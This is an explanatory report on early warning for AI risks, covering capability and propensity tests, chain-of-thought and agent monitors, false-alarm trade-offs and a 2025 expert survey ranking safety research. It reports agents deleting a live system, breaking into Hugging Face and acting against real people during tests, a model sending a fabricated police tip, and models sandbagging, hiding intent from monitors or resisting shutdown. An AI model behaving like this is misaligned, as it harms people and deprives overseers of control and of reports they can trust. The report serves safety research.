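# Early warning and monitoring of AI risks as a research priority

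## What is early warning for AI risks, and what would it detect?

Early warning for AI risks means detecting a danger from an AI system and telling someone who can act in time to reduce the harm. People who do this work forecast what future systems will be able to do, test new systems for dangerous abilities, watch systems while they run and collect reports of what has gone wrong. Much of this work relies on monitoring, the continuous or repeated observation of AI systems or their effects for signs of danger. Specialists in a 2025 survey ranked this kind of research near the top of AI safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute already run testing or monitoring programmes.

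The term "early warning" comes from disaster management. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines an *early warning system* as one that combines monitoring, forecasting, communication and preparedness to enable "timely action" before a hazard strikes. By that definition, a flood gauge is only one part of an early warning system, which also includes the official who issues the warning and the residents who know where to go when they hear it.

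### From a sign to an action

Early warning for AI risks has four steps: someone detects a sign, interprets it, and tells a person or body able to respond, who then acts. UNDRR divides its own system slightly differently, starting with knowledge of the risk and ending with preparedness, but its caution that failure in one component can make the whole system fail also applies to AI. For illustration, if each of the four steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the full chain works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66 of the time, and about a third of dangers get through.

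All four steps have failed in practice. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and it went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The same article reports a failure to tell, in which OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. The familiar failures of the other two steps are older. A former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, writing in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), recalls that American agencies held several clues to the attacks of September 2001 but never put them together. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger launched and exploded after engineers at a NASA contractor had warned that cold weather could compromise its seals.

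People remember the warnings that preceded a disaster and forget the ones that came to nothing, so a list of ignored warnings like these can't show how often an institution should have acted. It does show that detection alone achieves little. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, saw the same problem in AI. Companies were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, but it was not clear what should happen when a test found one. They proposed a system in which "finders" discover the ability, "coordinators" sort the reports and pass them on, and "defenders" take countermeasures.

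### Why AI is thought to need it

An AI model is a network with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it on text and practice tasks rather than programming each ability, and find out afterwards what it can do. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) write in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that new abilities at the research frontier are "often unforeseen by their developers". A company could therefore produce a model skilled in deception, computer intrusion or weapons design without aiming for those skills.

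Some abilities go unnoticed even after a model is released. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason in steps. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought, and it later became one of the main things that monitors read.

Once an ability exists, it can spread as fast as people can copy software. A company that offers its model only as an online service can restrict or shut down access. No one can withdraw an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters and anyone can run it. A warning that arrives after publication can still help the people who defend hospitals, networks or laboratories. Kraprayoon and colleagues argued on similar grounds that defenders should hear of a dangerous ability before news of it leaks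 to the public.

By October 2026 the AI Security Institute saw risks emerging during development, before release, which used to be the obvious deadline for a warning (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). In a later letter to the British prime minister, the institute wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as Reuters reported in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this, so its warning is best read as expert judgement, not measurement.

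In *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), Shevlane presented to the public a framework developed with 20 colleagues. The group came from a dozen institutions, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the universities of Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto and Montréal. Much of the later practice follows the framework's outline. It addresses extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption.

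Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models, both earlier and small experimental ones, and tries to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. It repeats the tests at intervals during training. Before release, it tests again and gives outside researchers and auditors access. After release, it watches for behaviour that the tests missed and writes new tests in response. If a result is worrying, the developer should delay or pause training, look for the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model.

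The paper's rule for judging the results is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of causing extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it does not behave as its makers intend. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since it ignores how likely misuse or misalignment is. To deploy such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's behaviour.

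Early warning is meant to catch unforeseen abilities, but Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that weaker models show no sign of an ability that appears only above a certain scale. They called evaluation necessary but "*not sufficient*", and expected that nobody would think of every route to disaster and that good test results might create false confidence.

### Four kinds of sign

A warning system can monitor what models can do, what they tend to do, what running agents are doing, and what has already gone wrong in the world.

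Dangerous-capability evaluations test a model for abilities that could lead to harm. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities to test for, including cyber-offence, persuasion, help with acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", which includes breaking out of its local environment and obtaining computing power. In a cyber test, evaluators might place a model in a practice network and record how far into it the model gets.

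Research on pathogens shows why such a sign needs interpreting. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two results in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. In one study, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the physical laboratory work, and access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed several stages of it. The first result shows that AI helped people write a plan, which is still some way from producing a virus. Musheno proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular kind of person to a particular harm, given the skills, materials and money that person already has.

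Separate tests, called propensity evaluations, examine what a model tends to do. A model may obediently help a criminal, or break its operator's rules while trying to be helpful. The tests look for behaviour such as deceiving users, exceeding instructions or resisting shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues call them alignment evaluations and expected them to be the hardest tests to build. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

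The third kind of sign comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can delete files or send messages while its user is away. Developers therefore often use one AI model to monitor another, reading the agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, called its chain of thought, as the AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). For example, a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves this out (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). These signs can lose their value within hours. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar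 and Nguyen, 2026).

Early warning would also detect incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix, deleted the live system to rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as typical of a gap between laboratory testing and real use, where an agent encounters old software it was never tested against and operators who do not fully understand it. Outsiders can also look for incidents in publicly shared conversations with AI systems. The paper rates these conversations among the most useful and accessible evidence, and reports that a British observatory has used them to document hundreds of real-world incidents.

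An incident can warn of later ones, but the warning comes too late for the people already harmed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people. The Institute resumed most testing only after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Kraprayoon and colleagues prefer warnings about capabilities because those can arrive before the first serious incident. This argument is strong for risks where a single event could kill thousands. Incident reports may well be more useful for faults whose harm builds up through many small accidents, since they show what happens outside the laboratory.

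### How much time a warning leaves

Lead time is the time between the detection of a danger and the harm it would cause. Only part of it is usable, because people need time to respond:

**margin = lead time − (time to interpret + time to decide + time to act)**

The time to decide includes the time the warning takes to reach the decision-makers. If the margin is negative, even an accurate warning comes too late.

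Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model can guide novices through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. A rival soon publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, and somebody uses it to cause an outbreak 120 days after the laboratory's test. Outside biologists take 30 days to repeat the test and agree on what it means. The laboratory, the government and the companies that sell synthetic DNA then take 50 days to agree on stricter screening of orders, and the companies take another 55 days to put the screening in place. The margin is 120 − (30 + 50 + 55) = −15 days, so the screening starts 15 days after the outbreak, even though the finding was correct and everyone responding to it did their job.

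Earlier detection would have helped, but so would a faster decision. If the parties had agreed in advance what a positive result would trigger, and cut the 50 days to 10, the margin would have been 25 days. Capability thresholds serve this purpose. They are levels of ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will take stated precautions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, offers smaller developers a template for such a policy, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. It pairs each dangerous ability with precautions and has a blank for the name of the team that must alert the chief executive. It also includes "early warning thresholds", which are test scores set low enough that a developer can have some confidence that a model scoring below them has not reached the danger level.

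Testing at intervals also reduces lead time. METR's template calls for a full round of tests at least every six months, and whenever a model has used four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. An ability that emerges the day after a test, through better tools or further training, could go unseen for almost half a year. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this with "alert thresholds", which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes from the company's policy. The company sets them low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment.

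The lead time also determines which responses are possible. PrepareCenter's *Early Warning Systems* notes that disaster planners distinguish between preparing before the season, evacuating, and taking cover. With AI, a year's notice might allow new legislation, while a few minutes' notice allows little beyond cutting an agent's connection. OpenAI built new monitors after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, then ran the records of the break-in through them. The monitors raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would give a security team on call ample time to respond, but would give a ministry hardly any.

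### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a real danger, or it can raise a false alarm when there is no danger. Most detectors score each case by how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. Harmless and dangerous cases can get similar scores. For example, an agent that deletes a thousand files may be sabotaging a project or tidying it up. Lowering the cut-off therefore catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. A better detector can reduce both errors at once.

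When dangerous runs are rare, catching a few more of them can mean many more false alarms. If ten of 100,000 agent runs are dangerous, a monitor with a strict cut-off might catch six and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless runs, or about 100. With a looser cut-off, it might catch nine and wrongly flag 1%, or about 1,000. The looser cut-off catches three more dangerous runs but adds about 900 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is genuine.

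OpenAI has chosen to accept false alarms at the first stage of its monitoring, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Detectors that use little computing power read a model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a concern, and a more capable AI reviewer then examines what they flag. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the first stage passed as harmless, to find what the detectors missed. The later stages can dismiss many of the false alarms, but each check takes time and computing power, and people still have to review the doubtful cases. Srikumar and Nguyen note that computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of those working in security operations centres report burnout.

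False alarms therefore use up time as well as patience. If a person needs ten minutes for each of the roughly 1,000 alarms in the looser case above, the review takes about 168 working hours. A genuine alarm near the back of that queue has been detected, but nobody has interpreted it yet, and the wait reduces the margin.

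## What did experts say when asked to rank safety research?

The claim that specialists rank early warning near the top of AI safety research comes from a survey with 53 respondents, published in May 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers whether solving the problems in each area of technical work would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and whether about $10 million would bring real progress in that area.

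### How the survey worked

O'Brien and colleagues first listed 105 research areas in 20 categories. They started from a published review of unsolved problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and revised the list after talking to about 15 experts. The list covers work on a model or its immediate surroundings, such as training methods, tests, monitoring tools and hardware security. The team deliberately left out governance and policy.

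They then invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers they had picked as examples of work in each area. The first 470 invitations went out on 21 December 2024, and another 45 followed in February 2025 to people in categories that had drawn few answers. By 4 March, 53 people had rated at least one area, a response rate of 10.3% (the paper gives 10.6%). Among the 43 who described themselves, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise, 7% named public policy or governance, and only one worked mainly for a government.

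The team asked respondents to rate only the areas they knew. Each respondent picked one or more categories, read a short description of every area in those categories, and could skip an area or answer "I don't know". This produced 546 assessments, about ten per respondent and five per area.

For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that "resolving the core challenges" of the area and implementing the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million" over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's problems.

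The ranking uses the product of the two averages:

**promise score = mean importance × mean tractability**

Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, and their averages of 4.67 and 4.22 multiply to a promise score of 19.70 out of a maximum of 25. Multiplication favours areas that do well on both questions. Scores of 4 and 4 give 16, while 5 and 3 give 15, although both pairs add up to 8. The team excluded 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76 to rank.

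### The areas that came out on top

| Rank | Research area | Promise | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting how capabilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
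| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Detecting latent or unmeasured capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 7 | Metrics and evaluations for multi-agent systems | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| 9 | Measuring the cyber threat from advanced AI | 18.06 | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
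| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 18.00 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |

The top area is called "Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns". Researchers in this area try to predict which abilities will appear in larger models, and look for regular relationships between a model's size and its performance on a particular task. The sixth area concerns abilities that existing tests have missed, some of which may be hidden because a model is "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. All six multi-agent areas, which deal with groups of interacting AI agents, ranked in the top 18.

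O'Brien and colleagues concluded that eight of the top ten areas would help society avoid being caught unprepared by a sudden advance in harmful capabilities. They counted forecasting, agent monitoring and six areas that evaluate dangerous capabilities. The other two appear to be multi-agent security and managing conflicts between values. The count is slightly generous, because multi-agent metrics covers how altruistic or spiteful agents are as well as their dangerous abilities, and excluding it would leave seven.

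No respondent rated an area called "early warning". The web page for IAPS's *Expert Survey* describes the most promising directions as centred on "robust early warning and monitoring of AI risks", and the abstract of a conference version with the same title repeats the phrase. The scores came from the respondents, but the authors chose this description, and two of them, O'Brien and Kraprayoon, already had an interest in the idea because they had proposed an early warning system for AI in 2024.

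Experts agreed strongly on two of these areas. O'Brien and colleagues measured agreement by the variance of the ratings, roughly their average squared distance from the mean, and averaged it across the two questions. Detecting latent capabilities had a variance of 0.29, the lowest they reported, and agent monitoring had 0.47. The most disputed area in the survey, building AI systems whose safety can be formally verified, had 2.80.

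Because ratings are whole numbers, the individual answers for these two areas can be worked out from the published averages and variances. All 16 people who rated latent capabilities agreed that $10 million would bring measurable progress, four of them strongly. Seven strongly agreed that the area was important, eight agreed and one was neutral. Of the nine people who rated agent monitoring, seven strongly agreed that it was important, one agreed and one was neutral. Three strongly agreed that $10 million would bring measurable progress, five agreed and one was neutral.

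### Some kinds of monitoring ranked much lower

Respondents did not favour monitoring in general. "Continuous monitoring, advanced threat detection, and incident response" came 33rd, with a promise score of 14.33. In this security work, defenders look for intruders or disloyal employees in the systems that hold an AI model. Hardware-integrated monitoring, which builds tamper-evident seals and secure logs into the equipment, came 49th with 12.50. Detecting secretly modified models or poisoned training data came 52nd with 12.00.

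All three protect models from people or detect when people have tampered with them. The monitoring and testing areas in the top ten mostly concern what a model can do or is doing. The ranking therefore gives much more support to a tool that reads an agent's actions than to one that records who has opened a server.

Part of the gap may come from who rated each area. Respondents chose which categories to rate, so a different small group scored each one, and some groups may have scored more harshly than others. At most seven people rated any area of hardware and infrastructure security. Continuous monitoring came second of the seven areas in that category, so its raters thought better of it than its overall rank of 33rd suggests. Hardware-integrated monitoring came sixth, so its low overall rank probably reflects its raters' view.

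Comparisons within a category are more reliable because largely the same people made them. Agent monitoring led its category with a score of 19.70. The next area, evaluating the safety of the tools that agents receive, scored 15.99, and each had nine raters. That gap of 3.71 points is wider than the gap between first and tenth place in the whole survey. Detecting latent capabilities led its category by a smaller margin, scoring 18.59 against 17.40 for general work on evaluation methods.

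Too few people rated evaluations of automated AI research and development for the survey to rank them. These evaluations test whether a model could improve AI systems without human help. The other three areas in the same category ranked second, third and fifth, but the survey does not show whether this one would have ranked as high. Auditing mechanisms, which include continuously logging and assessing a model's behaviour, also went unranked.

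The list contained very little about what happens after someone detects a danger. Incident response appears in the name of the 33rd area, but no item covered who should receive a warning or what they should do with it, because the team had left out governance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) included institutional work in its list, and information and incident sharing ranked second for importance.

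### How much one more answer would change

Forecasting got a perfect importance score because all three people who rated it chose "strongly agree". If one had chosen "agree" instead, the area would have scored 19.83 and come third.

Suppose instead that a fourth person had rated its importance and a fifth its tractability, and that each had given a neutral 3. For simplicity, this can be treated as one extra respondent who answered both questions:

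importance = (5 + 5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 4 = 4.50

tractability = (4 × 4.25 + 3) ÷ 5 = 4.00

promise = 4.50 × 4.00 = 18.00

Forecasting would fall from first place to joint ninth. The same neutral answers would lower the score for latent capabilities only from 18.59 to 17.93, because 16 people had already rated that area. The table shows the same calculation for each of the top six areas, changing one score at a time.

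| Research area | Promise as published | With one neutral rater added | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting how capabilities emerge | 21.25 | 18.00 | 1st to joint 9th |
| CBRN evaluations | 20.22 | 17.00 | 2nd to joint 14th |
| Evaluating deception and related behaviour | 20.19 | 17.60 | 3rd to 11th |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 18.45 | 4th to 6th |
| Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 16.80 | 5th to 17th |
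| Detecting latent capabilities | 18.59 | 17.93 | 6th to 10th |

Latent capabilities would fall four places despite its small drop in score. Only 0.59 points separate sixth place from tenth, so exact ranks are uncertain even for areas with many raters.

A new respondent would also probably rate several areas at once. CBRN, deception and cyber evaluations belong to the same category, and the same three or four people probably supplied most of their ratings. If one more person had chosen that category and rated every area in it 3, deception evaluations would have finished ninth, CBRN evaluations joint 13th and cyber evaluations 17th. Their second, third and fifth places may largely reflect the opinion of one very small group rather than three separate findings.

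More responses could also have raised an area's rank. Control mechanisms for untrusted models, which let people use a model safely even if it may be working against them, tied for 15th with a score of 17.00 from four raters. If a fifth rater had given the area two 5s, it would have ranked seventh.

An average of only a few ratings is more likely to be extreme, because each person's opinion counts for more. Six of the top ten areas had only three or four raters on at least one question, and the bottom three areas had three raters each. Some of the top areas are probably there partly by luck.

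Keeping only the areas with at least five ratings on both questions reduces the role of luck. Agent monitoring then ranks first and latent capabilities second, followed by three multi-agent areas. Early warning still leads, but forecasting and the evaluations for CBRN, deception and cyber drop out. The survey is much better evidence for monitoring agents and looking for hidden abilities than for the area that ranked first in the full list.

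Research on health priorities suggests how many raters a stable list needs. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) reanalysed an exercise in which 91 people had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. They drew thousands of random samples of the 91 people and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the original top 20. Samples of 15 people typically reproduced 12 of the 20 ideas. Samples of about 55 people reproduced 15, and larger samples did little better.

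The AI survey had 53 respondents, but they split up among 20 categories, so each area had at most 16 raters and often only three or four. In the health exercise, the scorers all received the same 205 ideas. Yoshida and colleagues' samples should therefore be compared with the number of raters per AI area, and their smallest sample was 15. The two exercises used different rating scales, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to trust the exact order of the AI areas.

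Yoshida and colleagues also found that the rankings depended on who scored the ideas. Researchers and non-researchers shared only ten of their top 20 ideas, and scorers from richer and poorer countries shared eight. Some of that difference comes from the smaller size of the groups, but the finding is still a reason to expect that a panel with more security officials or public health specialists would have ranked the AI areas differently.

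The paper also contains mistakes that affect the printed ranks. O'Brien and colleagues write that their list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but the 11th and 12th entries have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Applying the rule would replace them with the areas ranked 16th and 19th in the full results. Latent capabilities is sixth in the tables but seventh in the text, and evaluation methodology is 14th in the tables but 12th in the text. The ranks given here are from the full results in the paper's appendix.

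None of these slips changes which areas make up the top ten. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped for more respondents. They write that the small sample and uneven coverage limit statistical confidence, and that readers should treat the results "as directional".

### Experts rating their own fields

Respondents may have favoured their own work, a problem that more answers would not remove. O'Brien and colleagues invited people because they had published in the listed areas, then asked them to rate the areas they knew. The survey's introduction also told them that the results would help guide funders. A researcher who builds cyber evaluations could therefore have been advising funders on whether to pay for more cyber evaluations. The survey was anonymous, so the team could not check whether this happened.

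This need not involve dishonesty, since people often choose a field because they think it matters, and those who think so most strongly may be the most likely to answer a survey about it. About nine in ten of the people invited did not respond, and their views are unknown. Yoshida and colleagues did not resolve the same problem in the health exercise.

Respondents' bias toward their own fields would significantly change the order only if it was stronger in some fields than in others. The bias was certainly not universal. The three people who chose to rate research on how training algorithms find good solutions gave it an average of 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability, and it came last.

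### What two years and $10 million favour

The tractability question favors work that can show results quickly and cheaply. A small team can write a new test for cyber skills and run it on several models within two years. Securing the supply chain for AI hardware takes longer and involves many companies. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their time limit and budget disadvantage long-term or expensive research, and say they chose these limits to help funders with near-term decisions.

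Forecasting, testing and monitoring account for nine of the eleven areas with a published tractability score of 4.2 or more, but only five of the thirteen with an importance score of 4.5 or more. Early warning therefore owes much of its lead to the belief that modest funding would achieve a lot. A funder with more money and patience would find other candidates, such as controlling access to AI models, which tied for third on importance but came 44th on promise.

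The word "measurable" may also have helped evaluation research, which produces measurements and so can easily show progress. A better understanding of how models reason could be just as valuable but give researchers little to measure after two years.

O'Brien and colleagues go further and describe this kind of work as underfunded relative to its importance, but the rating questions did not cover current spending. Their evidence from respondents is that five of the 31 people who prioritised these areas wrote that a lack of money for top talent was the main obstacle.

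### What the scores mean

A 4 on an agreement scale means more agreement than a 2, but not necessarily twice as much. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* raises this objection to a widely used way of assessing how a process might fail, in which people rate severity, probability and detectability and multiply the three ratings. The ratings show order but not the distances between items, so their product has no clear meaning. The promise score has the same problem, so a score of 20 does not mean that an area is twice as promising as one with a score of 10.

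The choice of arithmetic makes little difference to the top of this ranking. Scoring answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would change every promise score but not the order of the top ten areas. Adding the two averages instead of multiplying them would keep the same ten areas at the top, with some ties, and research on how LLMs reason would share ninth place. The number of raters is a much bigger weakness than the multiplication.

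A harder problem is that the scale records how sure people are that an area's benefit would be significant, not how large they think the benefit would be. Someone may strongly agree that two areas would each "significantly reduce" the risk of severe harm, and so give both a 5, while believing that one would prevent ten times as many deaths as the other.

Multiplying importance by tractability also does not give the reduction in risk that a funder would get for the money. Importance is the benefit of solving an area's main problems, while tractability is the progress that $10 million would bring, which might fall far short of solving them. Suppose a perfect forecast of dangerous capabilities would prevent many disasters, and $10 million would make today's forecasts slightly better. Forecasting could then score highly on both questions even if the slightly better forecasts prevented nothing.

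The importance question also told respondents to assume that the solutions had been put into practice. A rater thinking about CBRN evaluations could reasonably imagine a laboratory running a reliable test, getting a worrying result and holding back the model. The score would then include the benefit of acting on the warning, although the research would supply only the test. Respondents may well doubt that companies and governments would act, but the survey had no separate question about that.

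### Answers from early 2025

The last answers arrived in March 2025, so even the newest were 19 months old by October 2026. When O'Brien and colleagues published the results, they could already point to new problems raised by reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions that were missing from the list. The team suggested continuously updating a future version of the survey.

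Respondents answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before that year's other incidents. Such events could make agent monitoring seem more important. They could also make it seem less tractable, if people concluded that the remaining problems were harder than they had thought or that companies were already spending far more than $10 million on them.

The tractability scores were forecasts about the following two years, a period that ends between December 2026 and March 2027. Researchers will soon be able to check whether the highly rated areas made the progress that respondents expected, though judging the effect of an extra $10 million would require knowing what had been spent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a larger panel of 272 experts to rate the severity of AI risks but not the feasibility of reducing them, so its results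 cannot update the promise scores.

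## Do other groups of experts agree?

Other experts strongly support testing and monitoring AI models, but no other group has ranked the same list of research areas. As of October 2026, O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have repeated their 2025 survey. The closest comparisons covered different questions: what AI companies should do, which risks are most severe, which security projects deserve effort, and which technical problems researchers should work on. Only the last two directly concern research priorities, and only the one on security projects produced a ranking.

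### Wide support for testing and monitoring

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people and 51 replied, about half of them from AI companies. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

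About 98% agreed that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the same share agreed that companies should closely monitor deployed systems and how people use them. In each case, only one respondent did not agree. The average scores were 1.9 for testing and 1.7 for monitoring.

Those results are less striking next to the rest of the survey. On average, 85.2% of respondents supported each practice, and they disagreed in only 4.5% of all ratings. Schuett and colleagues suspect their abstract wording made it easier to agree. Respondents also had no budget to divide, so they could support testing, audits and better security all at once.

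Experts can also support a practice without wanting more research on it. A company may need new science to test whether its model is hiding an ability, but reporting an accident mostly takes willingness. The survey is good evidence that experts wanted companies to test and monitor, but weak evidence that they would have spent research money on testing and monitoring first.

Respondents were less keen on telling outsiders. Notifying a government before deploying a powerful system scored 0.9, and notifying other AI companies scored 0.4, the lowest of the 50. Notifying a government averaged 0.5 among company staff and 1.5 among academics, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Pausing development after a test finds dangerous capabilities scored much higher, at 1.6. These experts supported detecting dangers and having the company that detects them act, but gave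 only weak support to passing on a warning.

Transparency did better in a later survey. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 specialists in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure judged 27 ways of reducing risk. They highlighted outside scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency as key principles. They too judged safety measures rather than research.

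### The dangers experts rate highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri and colleagues, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers between rounds and can revise their own. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about and could explain their ratings. In October and again in November, they saw how others had answered and why, and could change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, whereas no area in the 2025 research survey had more than 16.

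For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Participants did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments kept their existing practices. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

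Under business as usual, participants gave AI with dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% probability of causing catastrophic harm, the highest published figure for any of the risks. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the panel's average rather than the spread of individual opinions. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%.

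Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at about 12%. Inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power, were each at about 11%.

A loss of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic, as would a million deaths, so a one-in-five chance of catastrophe doesn't mean a one-in-five chance of a million deaths. Experts may have had very different disasters in mind. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people rating their own field may be especially worried about it. The percentages can't be added together, since the risks overlap. For example, a pathogen designed with an AI model's help could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

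The results suggest that a warning system should both test models and watch for people trying to misuse them. Harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" requires a person to use AI as a weapon, whereas dangerous capabilities could also cause harm by accident or because a model acts against its makers' intentions.

National security practitioners share the concern about cyberattacks. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 of them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that respondents ranked AI's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities first among cybersecurity risks by a wide margin. The survey closed before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

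Testing a model would not reveal environmental harm, unemployment or concentrated power. Detecting them would require tracking energy use, employment figures and the ownership of computing power, which none of the top ten areas in the 2025 research survey covers. If the Delphi panel is right about the dangers, a warning system built only from those ten areas would miss three of the five risks that remain above 10% after mitigations.

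The Delphi ratings can't show which research to fund, since they leave out how hard each risk would be to reduce. Suppose $10 million of research could lower either one risk from 20% to 19% or another from 6% to 3%. If the two disasters were equally bad, the money would do three times as much good if spent on the smaller risk.

Comparing the two scenarios does not solve this. The probability for dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points with mitigations, but the survey did not specify the mitigations. Some participants may have imagined better monitoring and others strict regulation. Risks that start with a higher probability can also fall by more percentage points.

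### Important projects are often expensive

Gekker and colleagues came closer to the 2025 survey by ranking work that people could do. Their *AI Security Priorities* covers projects such as protecting models from theft, writing standards and controlling what AI agents may do. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of the projects. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and researchers counted how many substantial efforts already existed. The team then calculated:

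**cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

Dividing by existing efforts favours neglected projects, an adjustment that the 2025 survey's promise score lacked.

| Rank | Most important projects | Score | Most cost-effective projects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | Hub for AI security resources | 2.29 |
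| 2 | Sharing government intelligence on threats with AI companies | 46.75 | Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 1.74 |
| 3 | Rules for how AI agents interact with the outside world | 46.00 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 1.27 |
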